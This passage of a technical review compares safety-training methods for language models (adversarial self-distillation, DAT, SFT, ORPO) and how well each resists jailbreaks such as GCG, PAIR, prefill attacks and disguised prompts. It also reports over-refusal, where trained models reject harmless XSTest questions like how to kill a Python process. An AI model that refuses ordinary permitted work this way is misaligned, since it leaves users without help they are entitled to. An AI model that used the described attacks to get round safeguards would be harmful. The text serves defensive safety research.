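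Liu and colleagues also attacked several versions of Qwen3-4B with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests. Their version of the attack is meant to make the model skip its reasoning and begin with a compliant answer. It succeeded on 21% of requests to the original model, 12% after ThinkSafe, 17% after EOPSA and 37% after OPSA. OPSA had done better than ThinkSafe against PAIR and a related attack, TAP, so it was not weaker in general. Its result here fits a model that relies mainly on its first decision, since such a model would be vulnerable to an attack that overrides that decision. But ThinkSafe trains only on stored safe answers, so a lack of practice at recovery can't easily explain why it did so much better than OPSA.

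## Adversarial self-distillation: a direct test of recovery

The tests of OPSA and ThinkSafe do not show whether those models learned to return to a refusal after a compliant opening or only to open with a refusal under attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call the first ability *recovery* and the second *safe entry*. They built a training method around this distinction and then tested for it. The method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), trains a model on harmful answers that it writes under attack, using its own response to the same request without the attack as the guide.

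A model can also fail in the opposite direction by opening with a refusal and then complying. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, gave 110 HarmBench requests to a Qwen coding model after harmful fine-tuning. On 68 of them, the model's initial preference to refuse scored between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of those 68 answers went on to include harmful content. A good first token therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer, although models whose safety training hasn't been deliberately damaged should do better.

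### What stored answers leave undetermined

A tree with two branches illustrates the theory behind ASD. Suppose that an attacked prompt leads to only two possible first words, "I" and "Sure", and that SFT uses the stored refusal "I cannot help with that". Two models could fit this refusal equally well and still behave as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "I" | 98% | 98% |
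| Starts with "Sure" | 2% | 2% |
| Refuses after "I" | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses after "Sure" | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses overall | 100% | 98% |

The SFT loss depends only on probabilities along the stored refusal, so it is the same for both models. Their refusal rates differ by two percentage points without prefilling and by 100 points when a tester prefills "Sure".

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' first proposition generalises this example. Suppose the loss never evaluates the model at a compliant prefix $w$ or any longer prefix beginning with $w$, and that both refusals and harmful answers are possible from there. Two models can then have the same training loss even though one has a recovery probability of 1 at $w$ and the other has 0. Their overall refusal rates differ by no more than the probability of reaching $w$. The proof takes two models that are identical except after $w$, where one always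 refuses and the other always complies.

Adding a harmful answer to the training data and penalising it doesn't necessarily teach the model to recover. Suppose the stored harmful answer begins "Sure, here is", and the loss lowers the probability of "here" after "Sure,". The model can reduce that probability to zero and move it to "but I can't do that" or to "follow these steps", and both changes satisfy the penalty equally well. The second proposition generalises this. If the loss at a compliant prefix penalises only one harmful token and covers none of the alternatives, the recovery probability there can still be 0 or 1.

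Both propositions assume that the next-token distribution at each prefix can vary independently of the others, which isn't true of a network with shared weights. The propositions therefore establish what a loss requires of a model, but not what training will produce. Both Llama-2's recovery training and ThinkSafe generalised beyond their stored answers.

### Matching a teacher after a compliant opening

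The third proposition concerns a student that reads the attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$ and a teacher that reads the plain request $x$. Starting from the same prefix $w$, each has a probability distribution over every way the answer could continue. Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence of the student's distribution from the teacher's. Then

$$\left| r_{\text{student}}(\tilde{x}, w) - r_{\text{teacher}}(x, w) \right| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

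The proof has two steps. First, sorting continuations into refusals and non-refusals cannot increase the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions. Second, with only two outcomes, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two refusal probabilities. Therefore $2(r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{teacher}})^2 \le K(w)$, which gives the bound. The proof does not need the independence assumption.

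If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and $K(w)$ is 0.02, the student must recover at least 80% of the time. If $K(w)$ is 0.5, the guarantee falls to 40%, and from 2 upwards the bound allows any recovery probability. The bound also limits how much better than the teacher the student can be, so a student that closely matches a poor teacher will recover poorly too.

$K(w)$ equals the expected sum of the next-token divergences along continuations of $w$ that the student writes, so an on-policy sample that passes through $w$ gives an unbiased estimate of it. However, the inequality also holds with the two distributions swapped, so forward KL along continuations that the teacher writes after $w$ gives a bound of the same form. The argument therefore supports training after compliant prefixes, but it doesn't show that the student must write the rest of the answer.

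ASD's actual loss is also looser than $K(w)$, partly because it averages the divergence over tokens instead of summing it. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 2.56 over a 256-token answer, which is too large for the bound to be informative. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the theory and the implementation.

### DAT, the supervised baseline

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly and then trains it to behave well on them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that such training usually relies on too narrow a set of prompts, so a model may resist an optimised attack and still fail when someone rewords the request. The paper's method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write from left to right, to produce varied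 prompts for each stored harmful answer.

Training also adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the numerical vectors that represent the prompt, chosen to make the model fail. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DAT}} = \log \pi(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x + \delta) - \log \pi(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x + \delta)$$

Minimising the loss makes the stored harmful answer less likely and the stored refusal more likely. A separate penalty limits changes on ordinary prompts. In terms of the propositions, the loss gives the model a positive target at each point in the refusal, but within the harmful answer it only penalises the stored continuation.

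DAT's results show how much prompt coverage matters by itself. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising the number of different training prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the ASR of similar diffusion-written prompts from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered. Training on 16 prompts per request that rarely worked on the undefended model gave an ASR of 61%, higher than the 54% from training on a single effective prompt.

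### How ASD trains

Each round of ASD starts with about 228,000 attempts to attack the current model on 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks are GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, diffusion-written prompts and Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request. Successful attacks go into a training pool, which holds at most 16 prompts for each combination of request and attack.

The student then answers prompts from the pool, writing up to 256 tokens, and a judge model scores the answers. Only harmful answers contribute to the main loss:

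$$L_{\text{harm}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}),\; y \text{ harmful}} \; \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The teacher $\pi_T$ is the model as it was at the start of the round, so each round's trained student becomes the next teacher. In the Llama experiments, its prompt also includes an instruction to refuse, because the request is harmful. To save memory, the loss treats all tokens outside the teacher's 100 most likely as a single token.

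This is close to OPCT, but ASD adds new attacks in every round, a teacher that improves with the student, and a restriction to harmful answers. Compliant prefixes are rare in ordinary RL, and the restriction addresses this because every answer that counts contains some compliance. But harmful answers become scarce as the model improves. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the pool shrank from 5,784 prompts covering 99 requests in the first round to 11 prompts covering nine requests in the fifth. Only one of the 180 answers sampled in that last round contributed to the main loss.

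A second part of the loss, the *benign anchor*, limits changes to normal behaviour. The student answers harmless prompts, and the frozen teacher scores those answers given the same prompts. Without this anchor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered none of the 250 safe XSTest questions after one round of ASD.

### Attack success on JailbreakBench

Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated the models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, none of which appeared in training. Their main measure is the union ASR, the share of requests for which at least one attempt by any of five attacks succeeds. One of these attacks samples 1,000 answers to the plain request. All figures in the table are percentages.

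| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Union ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91 | 92 | 99 | 29 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 |
| with DAT | 6 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 |
| with ASD | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 |
| with DAT, then ASD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
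| with DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |
| with ASD | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |

On both models, PAIR accounts for most of the gap in union ASR between DAT and ASD. Without PAIR, DAT's union ASR on Qwen would be at most 19%, the sum of its other four columns, and ASD's would be at least 11%, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to at most eight. On Llama, it would shrink from 39 points to between seven and nine.

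Hu and colleagues had tested the same DAT models and reported much lower union rates, 18% on Qwen and 36% on Llama. On Qwen, their version of PAIR never succeeded against DAT, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues' stronger version succeeded on 35% of requests. The two teams' figures for the other attacks on that model differ by at most three points.

The higher figure for DAT is informative because a stronger attack is a fairer test of a defence. But ASD's training included PAIR attacks from the same implementation, though for different requests, while DAT's included no PAIR attacks. ASD's advantage may therefore come partly from familiarity with the attack rather than practice at recovery. Combining the methods gave the lowest union ASR, 1%, which suggests that they protect against partly different failures.

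The results come from one training run per configuration. The same judge model selected the harmful answers for training and scored the final test, so models trained with ASD may have learned to avoid what this judge labels harmful. For Llama, the researchers ran ten rounds and chose the fully tested round with the lowest union ASR. Union ASR was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth, still far below DAT's 47%.

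ASD cost little in multiple-choice accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen scored 78.9% originally, 78.2% after ASD and 77.3% after DAT.

### What the models write after a prefill

To test recovery, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 59 compliant answers that the original Qwen model had written to 30 JailbreakBench requests. They gave each trained model the plain request and up to the first 16 tokens of one of these answers, then sampled eight continuations. They sorted the continuations into direct refusals, harmful compliance, broken text (answers that stop almost at once or repeat in a loop) and *deflections*, meaning any other coherent and harmless continuation.

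On Qwen, DAT and ASD both refused almost every time when nothing was prefilled. DAT's direct refusals had disappeared by eight prefilled tokens, while ASD kept a substantial share of its own. ASD refused more often than DAT at every prefix length, although the gap narrowed as the prefix grew. This supports the distinction between safe entry and recovery, because two models that almost always began safely behaved very differently after a short compliant opening.

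Most of DAT's failures were broken text, and only a minority were compliance. In one example, the model wrote two lines of ordinary code and then repeated a single Chinese word. The second proposition allows for this, since a penalty on harmful tokens doesn't specify what should replace them. An attacker gains nothing from broken text, so ASD's better recovery on Qwen mainly improves the quality of safe answers and does much less to reduce harm.

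The advantage disappeared on Llama. After eight prefilled tokens, the ASD and DAT models each complied 9% of the time, and DAT refused directly more often (16% against 6%). After 16 tokens, ASD complied slightly more often than DAT (13% against 11%). Yet ASD reduced the union ASR most on Llama. Its robustness there must depend largely on something other than better recovery from these openings, such as starting harmful responses less often under attack.

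The classification is also rough. The judge scored one ASD continuation as harmful compliance even though it argued that gambling addicts should never take payday loans. Deflections range from firm corrections to text that starts on a harmful task but falls below the judge's threshold.

The prefill test also differs from the theory because the student reads the plain request, but it reads an attacked prompt in training and in the third proposition. The 16-token prefill is short compared with the 500-token harmful openings that Yang and colleagues used on other models.

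Another method has produced a similar improvement over SFT. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes training that aims to make a model internalise a safe role. On most of the base models in that study, prefilling increased ASR much less after this training than after standard SFT. ASD's resistance to prefills therefore isn't enough to show that on-policy sampling is the cause.

### One refusal or many

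DAT seems to have taught the models to repeat one refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of the 100 plain requests and counted how many of the 100,000 were different:

| Model | Different answers | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 99,699 | 0.03% |
| Qwen with DAT | 268 | 99.66% |
| Qwen with ASD | 99,981 | 0.01% |
| Qwen with DAT, then ASD | 77 | 99.89% |
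| Original Llama | 67,289 | 2.37% |
| Llama with DAT | 161 | 99.74% |
| Llama with ASD | 72,999 | 4.75% |

They also gave every model the same set of prewritten refusals and measured the probability each model assigned to them after a harmful request. Compared with the original Qwen, DAT raised the log-probability of its own stock phrase by 4.03 per token and lowered that of generic refusals by 45.5, so the model would almost never produce them. ASD raised both, by 1.04 and 0.75. After one round on the same attacks, SFT on Llama had a similar but milder effect than DAT, raising the log-probability of its own stock refusals by 0.63 and lowering that of generic ones by 0.48.

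A model with only one way to refuse may be unable to use it in the middle of an answer, because "Sorry, I can't do that." fits badly after half a sentence. That would help explain why DAT's output breaks down after a prefill. But varied refusals are not necessary for robustness to attacks on the prompt. The model trained with DAT and then ASD had the least varied answers in the table and the lowest union ASR. It probably learned its stock phrase from the DAT model, which was its first teacher.

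On-policy sampling is unlikely to be the main reason for ASD's variety. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) changed the prefix source and the KL direction separately while training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics. Reverse KL made the model's next-token choices less varied than forward KL did. Sampling from the student made them more varied, but that effect was a third to a half as large.

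They also found that reverse KL could make the variety collapse when a model acted as its own teacher on chemistry questions. ASD also uses reverse KL and self-distillation, so the loss does not guarantee varied refusals. The variety more likely comes from a teacher whose refusals were already varied and which stays frozen within each round.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

After ASD, Qwen answered fewer than a third of the safe XSTest questions. The increase in refusals was especially large for questions that use alarming words in a harmless sense:

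| Type of safe question | Refused by original Qwen | After DAT | After ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Harmless targets | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |

Each row covers only 25 questions, but the pattern suggests that the model reacts more to words such as "kill" than to the purpose of a request. Almost all of ASD's refusals on XSTest were indirect. For example, when asked how to terminate a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. Such answers contain some of the requested help, but a user would hardly find them acceptable.

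The choice of harmless training prompts may explain part of the problem. Qwen's anchor used ordinary chat prompts, while half of the prompts in Llama's were safe ones that resemble harmful ones. With that anchor, ASD on Llama answered slightly more XSTest questions than DAT did (44.0% against 42.4%), but only a little more than half as many as the original model. Llama's training also used a lower learning rate and an instructed teacher, so the anchor may not be the only reason for the better result.

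Over-refusal also makes the attack results on Qwen harder to interpret, because general caution improves safe entry even if the model has learned nothing about recovery. This is less of a concern in the comparison with DAT on Llama, because the two models answered similar shares of the XSTest questions.

### SFT on the same attacks

A smaller Llama experiment compared ASD with SFT on stored answers. The SFT target was the teacher's own answer to the plain request, much as in BCT. In the first round, both methods used the same attack pool and the same rules for selecting harmful answers.

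| Training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Union ASR | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 round | 51% | 40.4% |
| SFT, 2 rounds | 42% | 6.8% |
| SFT, 3 rounds | 2% | 3.6% |
| ASD, 1 round, same settings | 98% | 75.6% |
| Main ASD model, 7 rounds | 8% | 44.0% |

After one round, SFT was much more robust, but ASD was much more willing to answer harmless questions, so neither was clearly better. The main ASD model was closer to the one-round SFT model on over-refusal, answering about as many XSTest questions, and its union ASR was 43 points lower.

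This is the strongest sign in these experiments that ASD's training signal does more than increase caution. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the main model had seven rounds of new attacks, an instructed teacher and an anchor designed to limit over-refusal. SFT with the same additions might also have preserved more of the model's willingness to answer.

### Fixed answers and the direction of KL

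Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched version of ASD that trains on fixed answers or uses forward KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran both controls on reasoning tasks. They trained a small Llama model to imitate a larger one, varying the source of the answers, the direction of KL and the learning rate. The best average accuracy was 72% with the small model's own answers and 73% with the larger model's.

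The direction of KL mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked best on the student's own answers. ASD uses reverse KL, so a version trained on fixed answers with the same loss might do badly for a reason that wouldn't apply to forward KL. A fair test would need to try both directions of KL on both fixed answers and the student's own.

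One of their results does favour on-policy data. On a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle than they had trained on, models trained on student-written answers scored about 10 to 15 points higher, whichever direction of KL was used. ASD might benefit in a similar way, since an attack on refusal also takes a model beyond its training examples. But making a puzzle harder is a much milder change than adding an opponent who searches for weaknesses.

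### A student that recovers better than its teacher

Like OPCT and OPSA, ASD depends on a teacher that switches to refusing after a compliant opening. Another experiment by Piskorz and colleagues shows how this could fail. They instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and measured whether the student learned to do the same. With on-policy sampling and reverse KL, the student mostly kept reasoning in English. They suggest that once the student had begun in English, the teacher also favoured English, despite its instruction. A teacher given a half-written harmful answer could likewise continue it.

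Akhondzadeh and colleagues give one example in which the teacher did provide a useful signal. They replayed a harmful answer from the first round, using the Qwen model after four rounds as both student and teacher. At several points in the answer, the teacher's preferred tokens led back to a refusal. But this teacher had already been through four rounds of safety training, so the example doesn't show how well the original model would have corrected the same answer.

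On the prefill test, the trained student recovered more often than its first teacher. The third proposition doesn't explain this, because it only limits the distance between student and teacher. Replacing the teacher after each round may explain part of the improvement. Training on attacked prompts also made the model safer on plain requests, which are what the next teacher reads, so each student could learn from a better teacher. Liu and colleagues saw a similar gain in safety when they regularly replaced the teacher in OPSA-style training.

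The implemented loss could also contribute to the student's improvement. It multiplies each token's divergence by a weight that grows with the student's probability of writing that token, and gradients also flow through this weight. Minimising the product therefore tends to make the sampled tokens of harmful answers less likely, apart from any effect of matching the teacher. This effect resembles the penalty that RL applies to bad samples, and the proposition does not include it. Measuring the teacher's recovery in every round, and training one version without gradients through the weight, would show how much of the student's improvement comes from imitation.

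## Rival explanations of the same gap

ASD, OPCT and OPSA each changed several things along with the source of the prefixes, so other explanations of robustness gaps remain possible. Later refusal tokens may carry too little training signal, or attacked prompts may be too unlike the training prompts. On-policy methods may do better because of the kind of feedback they use. The fragility of refusal may also depend on how a model computes it.

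### Small gradients on later tokens

Pretraining already teaches a model how to continue "I cannot", so training on a stored refusal may teach it little beyond the first few words. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu and colleagues argue that this keeps safety training shallow even though the loss covers every token of the refusal.

Their proof uses a property of softmax, the function that turns a model's raw token scores $z$ into probabilities $p$. The derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores form the matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Suppose that one token has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their sum, and

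$$\|A\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(A^2) \le \mathrm{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 < 2\varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. Therefore, when the model is nearly certain of the next token, changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities.

With only two possible tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the size of $A$ is exactly $2p(1-p)$. SFT works with the logarithm of the probability, which divides the derivative by $p$, so the push on the correct token's score is $1-p$:

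| Token in the stored refusal | Its probability $p$ | Size of $A$ | Push from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word, which the model rarely chooses | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A word with one equally likely alternative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A later word that is nearly certain | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first word gets a push 90 times as strong as the nearly certain one. Real refusals are less predictable than this. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models assigned to the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would be acceptable.

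At that probability the push is still more than half as strong as on the first word, and an answer has many more late tokens than early ones. The lemma alone therefore doesn't show that late tokens contribute little. The full theorem extends the result to many training steps, but it limits how far the weights may move in total, and that limit itself helps keep the later distributions close to the base model's.

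The lemma also does not explain the prefill test, which uses compliant prefixes, because SFT on ordinary refusals has no loss term at those prefixes. If a training example places a refusal after a compliant prefix and the model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 0.99. Safety recovery examples therefore avoid the problem of small gradients, and Lyu and colleagues recommend similar training.

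The lemma is more informative about DPO. When the rejected answer is harmful, DPO trains on compliant prefixes, but the model already assigns a high probability to the next harmful word there, so lowering that probability produces only a small gradient. Training on a compliant prefix may have little effect unless the training also includes a refusal that continues from it.

### What the gradient account predicts

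Lyu and colleagues ran the control that Qi and colleagues' original Llama-2 experiment lacked. Using the same 256 harmful requests, they trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals to the plain requests, and another on the same refusals placed after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the ASR on prefill tests of four lengths:

| Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
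|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |

More refusal training alone doesn't produce recovery. The rates are higher than those of Qi and colleagues because the scoring counted any continuation without a common refusal phrase as a success, so some successes may be harmless or broken text.

Small gradients and exposure bias both predict this result, but their predictions would differ if developers kept the ordinary refusals and gave the later tokens more weight in the loss. If small gradients are the whole problem, the extra weight should make refusal more robust to prefilling. Exposure bias predicts little change, because those tokens would still follow the beginning of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

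The results on longer prefills slightly favour coverage. After the same training with 50-token openings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 1.3% with 25-token prefills and 4.2% with 50, but 20.6% with 75 and 29.0% with 100, so the jump comes just beyond the length used in training. But the increase was more gradual on Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and a longer harmful passage may simply be harder to abandon. The paper also shows that harmful continuation can be triggered after a long refusal, where training on harmful openings protects less well.

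Bach and colleagues give another reason for weak late gradients, and they apply it to SFT, DPO and RL from human feedback. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they affect many terms of the loss, while a late token affects few. As a test, they took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, without retraining it, lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did at each step. The attack success rate after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%.

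Safety training had apparently moved the model in the right direction at those compliant prefixes, but not far enough to change what it wrote. Exposure bias explains why the model would learn little there, but not why it learned anything. Training on ordinary refusals could have had some effect at these prefixes because the same weights are used for both. The intervention also raised the KL divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, compared with a normal maximum of about 1.8, so some of the blocked answers may have been unnatural text rather than refusals.

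The gradient argument also applies to on-policy training. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. Intuitively, if the recovery probability $r$ is zero at a compliant prefix, every continuation ends in harm and earns the same reward, so RL gets no signal favoring one over another. On this account, a model could sample such prefixes itself many times and still learn nothing from them.

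In the RECAP experiments, though, ordinary RL did much better than SFT on the prefilled test. Those were reasoning models, which can change course after a bad start, so many of the prefixes they reached could probably still have led to either outcome. Young's result suggests that practice helps only if it includes prefixes from which the model sometimes recovers and sometimes doesn't.

The training data may further concentrate the learning signal in the early tokens of an answer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features that distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one often lie in those tokens. A model trained on such data with a preference method would get most of its useful information near the start of each answer, whether or not it wrote the answers itself.

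### Unfamiliar prompts

Most jailbreaks change the request and leave the model to write the whole answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails on such requests. The first, *competing objectives*, is that an attack sets the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly against its training to refuse. The second, *mismatched generalisation*, is that the model learned in pretraining to understand a kind of request that its safety training never covered. In the earlier formula, both can raise $c$, the chance of a compliant opening, even if the recovery probability on plain requests is high.

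Wei and colleagues tested about 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, though one of them succeeded on 75% of the requests to GPT-4. But under other kinds of attack, Claude gave harmful answers to up to 84% of the requests, and each request got a harmful answer under at least one attack. Claude's training protected it against the kinds of prompts it had covered, but not much else. Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role play, so it may have learned to react to the format.

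Greater ability also created new weaknesses. GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret. Mismatched generalisation predicts this, because a more capable model can interpret more kinds of text than its safety training includes. Exposure bias gives no reason to expect it. These models are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on their particular weaknesses.

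The two explanations overlap. Wei and colleagues' argument for competing objectives rests partly on pretraining, which strongly favours continuing a response once it has started over abruptly reversing it. An attack aimed at the opening of the answer succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% for a control version with a neutral opening. This is weak evidence, since the difference is roughly seven requests against two, but it points to the same difficulty as the prefill test.

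Later work has developed the idea of missing prompts. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates both failure modes in terms of the domains of language covered during training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that RL-aligned models resist individually. If such a model fails on the combination, training on its own samples has not made up for the missing prompts. But a combined attack may be stronger for other reasons, so its success doesn't show that unfamiliarity is the cause.

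If the main problem is a narrow range of training prompts, widening that range for SFT should help as much as on-policy sampling does. The closest evidence is mixed. DAT became more robust with more training prompts per request, even though its answers were stored. BCT matched OPCT against static attacks but did worse against an adaptive attacker on at least one model. A model trained with SFT on the attacks used for ASD eventually became very robust, but only by refusing almost everything. None of these experiments varied prompt coverage and the source of the answers separately while holding over-refusal constant.

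The prefill test is the best evidence against the prompt account because it leaves the request unchanged. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-E4B refused nearly all plain requests but usually complied after a short prefill, a difference that unfamiliar requests can't explain.

It is less clear whether better recovery also protects against attacks on the prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful text in its answers, using only plain requests. After this training, GCG's attack success rate on 200 HarmBench requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and PAIR's fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. They did not run these attacks on a copy trained on ordinary refusals or report over-refusal, so the model may have become more cautious in general. In separate tests by Zhang and colleagues, recovery training did not protect a Gemma model against AutoDAN.

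### Feedback that comes with on-policy sampling

Methods that train on a model's own answers usually also penalise bad answers, grade every token or minimise reverse KL. If this feedback, rather than the sampling, produces the robustness, then training on stored answers with the same feedback should work just as well, and training on the model's own answers without it should improve robustness very little.

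If the starting model complies with a harmful prompt, the KL penalty in the usual RL objective pulls the trained model towards complying too. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proposes that, for harmful prompts, the penalty should instead compare the trained model with how the starting model behaves on a safe version of the prompt. The model still writes its own answers, so any resulting gain would come from the feedback rather than from on-policy sampling.

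In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO on three base models. All three methods use stored answers. In reasoning-augmented SFT, every stored answer begins with an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO, a preference method, raises the odds of a good answer relative to a rejected one. Each cell gives the percentages for the base model, SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO, in that order.

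| Model | ASR on WildJailbreak | ASR on StrongREJECT | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 47.8 / 45.3 / 21.8 | 65.5 / 34.3 / 6.7 / 1.2 | 6.0 / 59.6 / 42.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 44.2 / 38.6 / 3.4 | 72.1 / 31.0 / 7.9 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 36.0 / 0.8 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 35.3 / 36.6 / 18.8 | 33.3 / 7.4 / 4.3 / 3.8 | 17.2 / 62.4 / 24.0 / 32.0 |

On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against ORPO-trained models was less than 60% of the rate against SFT-trained models for every model tested, and less than a tenth of it for Gemma. The ORPO models also refused fewer harmless requests, so general caution can't explain the difference. Neither method used on-policy sampling, so a robustness gap of this size can appear without it.

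The cause is less certain, because the data differed too. SFT used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts obtained by matching the safety prompts with the larger collection they came from. ORPO's rejected answers also include compliant prefixes, which SFT's refusals lack, so an advocate of exposure bias could argue that it explains part of the gain. ORPO's advantage may not be general, since Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which its safety generalised worst of the methods tested. On Llama, ORPO also scored lower than SFT on 200 MMLU questions, with 28.5% accuracy against 35.5%.

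A self-published experiment by the AI company Baseten comes closer to isolating the source of the answers as a variable. In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on safety prompts. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model that was given a set of principles, adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that the student never saw. The student wrote the answers in one version of the experiment, and the teacher wrote them in the other. In both, the feedback at each token was the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities.

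The next test used 50 serious-sounding questions that make no sense, to see whether the model would object. The model improved noticeably when trained on answers the student had written, but not when trained on answers the teacher had written. It also didn't improve with GRPO, which gave each of the student's own answers a single score, or with SFT on answers that the same model had written and then revised. The successful version remained just as helpful on 50 similar questions rewritten to make sense, so it hadn't simply learned to object to everything.

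Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that on-policy answers and token-level feedback both matter and that neither is enough alone. SFT on revised answers failed, which also fits exposure bias, since revision removes the mistakes a model would need to practise correcting. But objecting to a nonsensical question is a different skill from refusing a disguised harmful request, and the experiment used one small model and no jailbreaks.

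The comparison also changes the loss along with the prefixes. This feedback reduces reverse KL on text the student wrote, as in OPCT, but on text the teacher wrote, the same update in effect minimises the squared difference between the two log probabilities. The teacher's answers might have worked better with forward KL, the natural choice for text from a teacher.

Studies of reasoning tasks have separated these factors more cleanly. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, changing the direction of the KL divergence raised accuracy more than changing the source of the prefixes. Piskorz and colleagues found that forward KL worked about equally well on the student's answers and the larger model's. The best evidence for on-policy sampling comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who kept the DPO loss the same and still got much better results from fresh answers than from stored ones. None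 of these studies measured refusal, so they don't show which pattern holds for safety training.

### How a model computes refusal

Two models may give the same refusals in training but compute them differently, and an attack may disrupt one computation more easily than the other. On this view, robustness depends on which mechanism the model learns in training, and practising recovery is only one possible way to learn a robust one.

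In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to a lack of reasoning. Based on causal interventions, they report that disguised requests succeed because models reject harmful prompts through a shallow mechanism without deep reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues trained on data from that work, and their results only partly support the claim. Adding reasoning greatly reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma compared with ordinary SFT. On WildJailbreak, it made only a small difference for those two models and none for Qwen.

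Nguyen and colleagues also measured a *refusal direction* at every layer of each model, defined as the difference between the average hidden states for 256 harmful prompts and for 256 harmless ones. In all three model families, the directions from SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew only gradually across the layers after reasoning-augmented SFT.

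To find out which parts of a model cause refusal, they ran it on a harmful prompt and replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from a harmless prompt. Let $S$ be how strongly the model's scores favour a refusing token over a complying one. The effect of the replacement is

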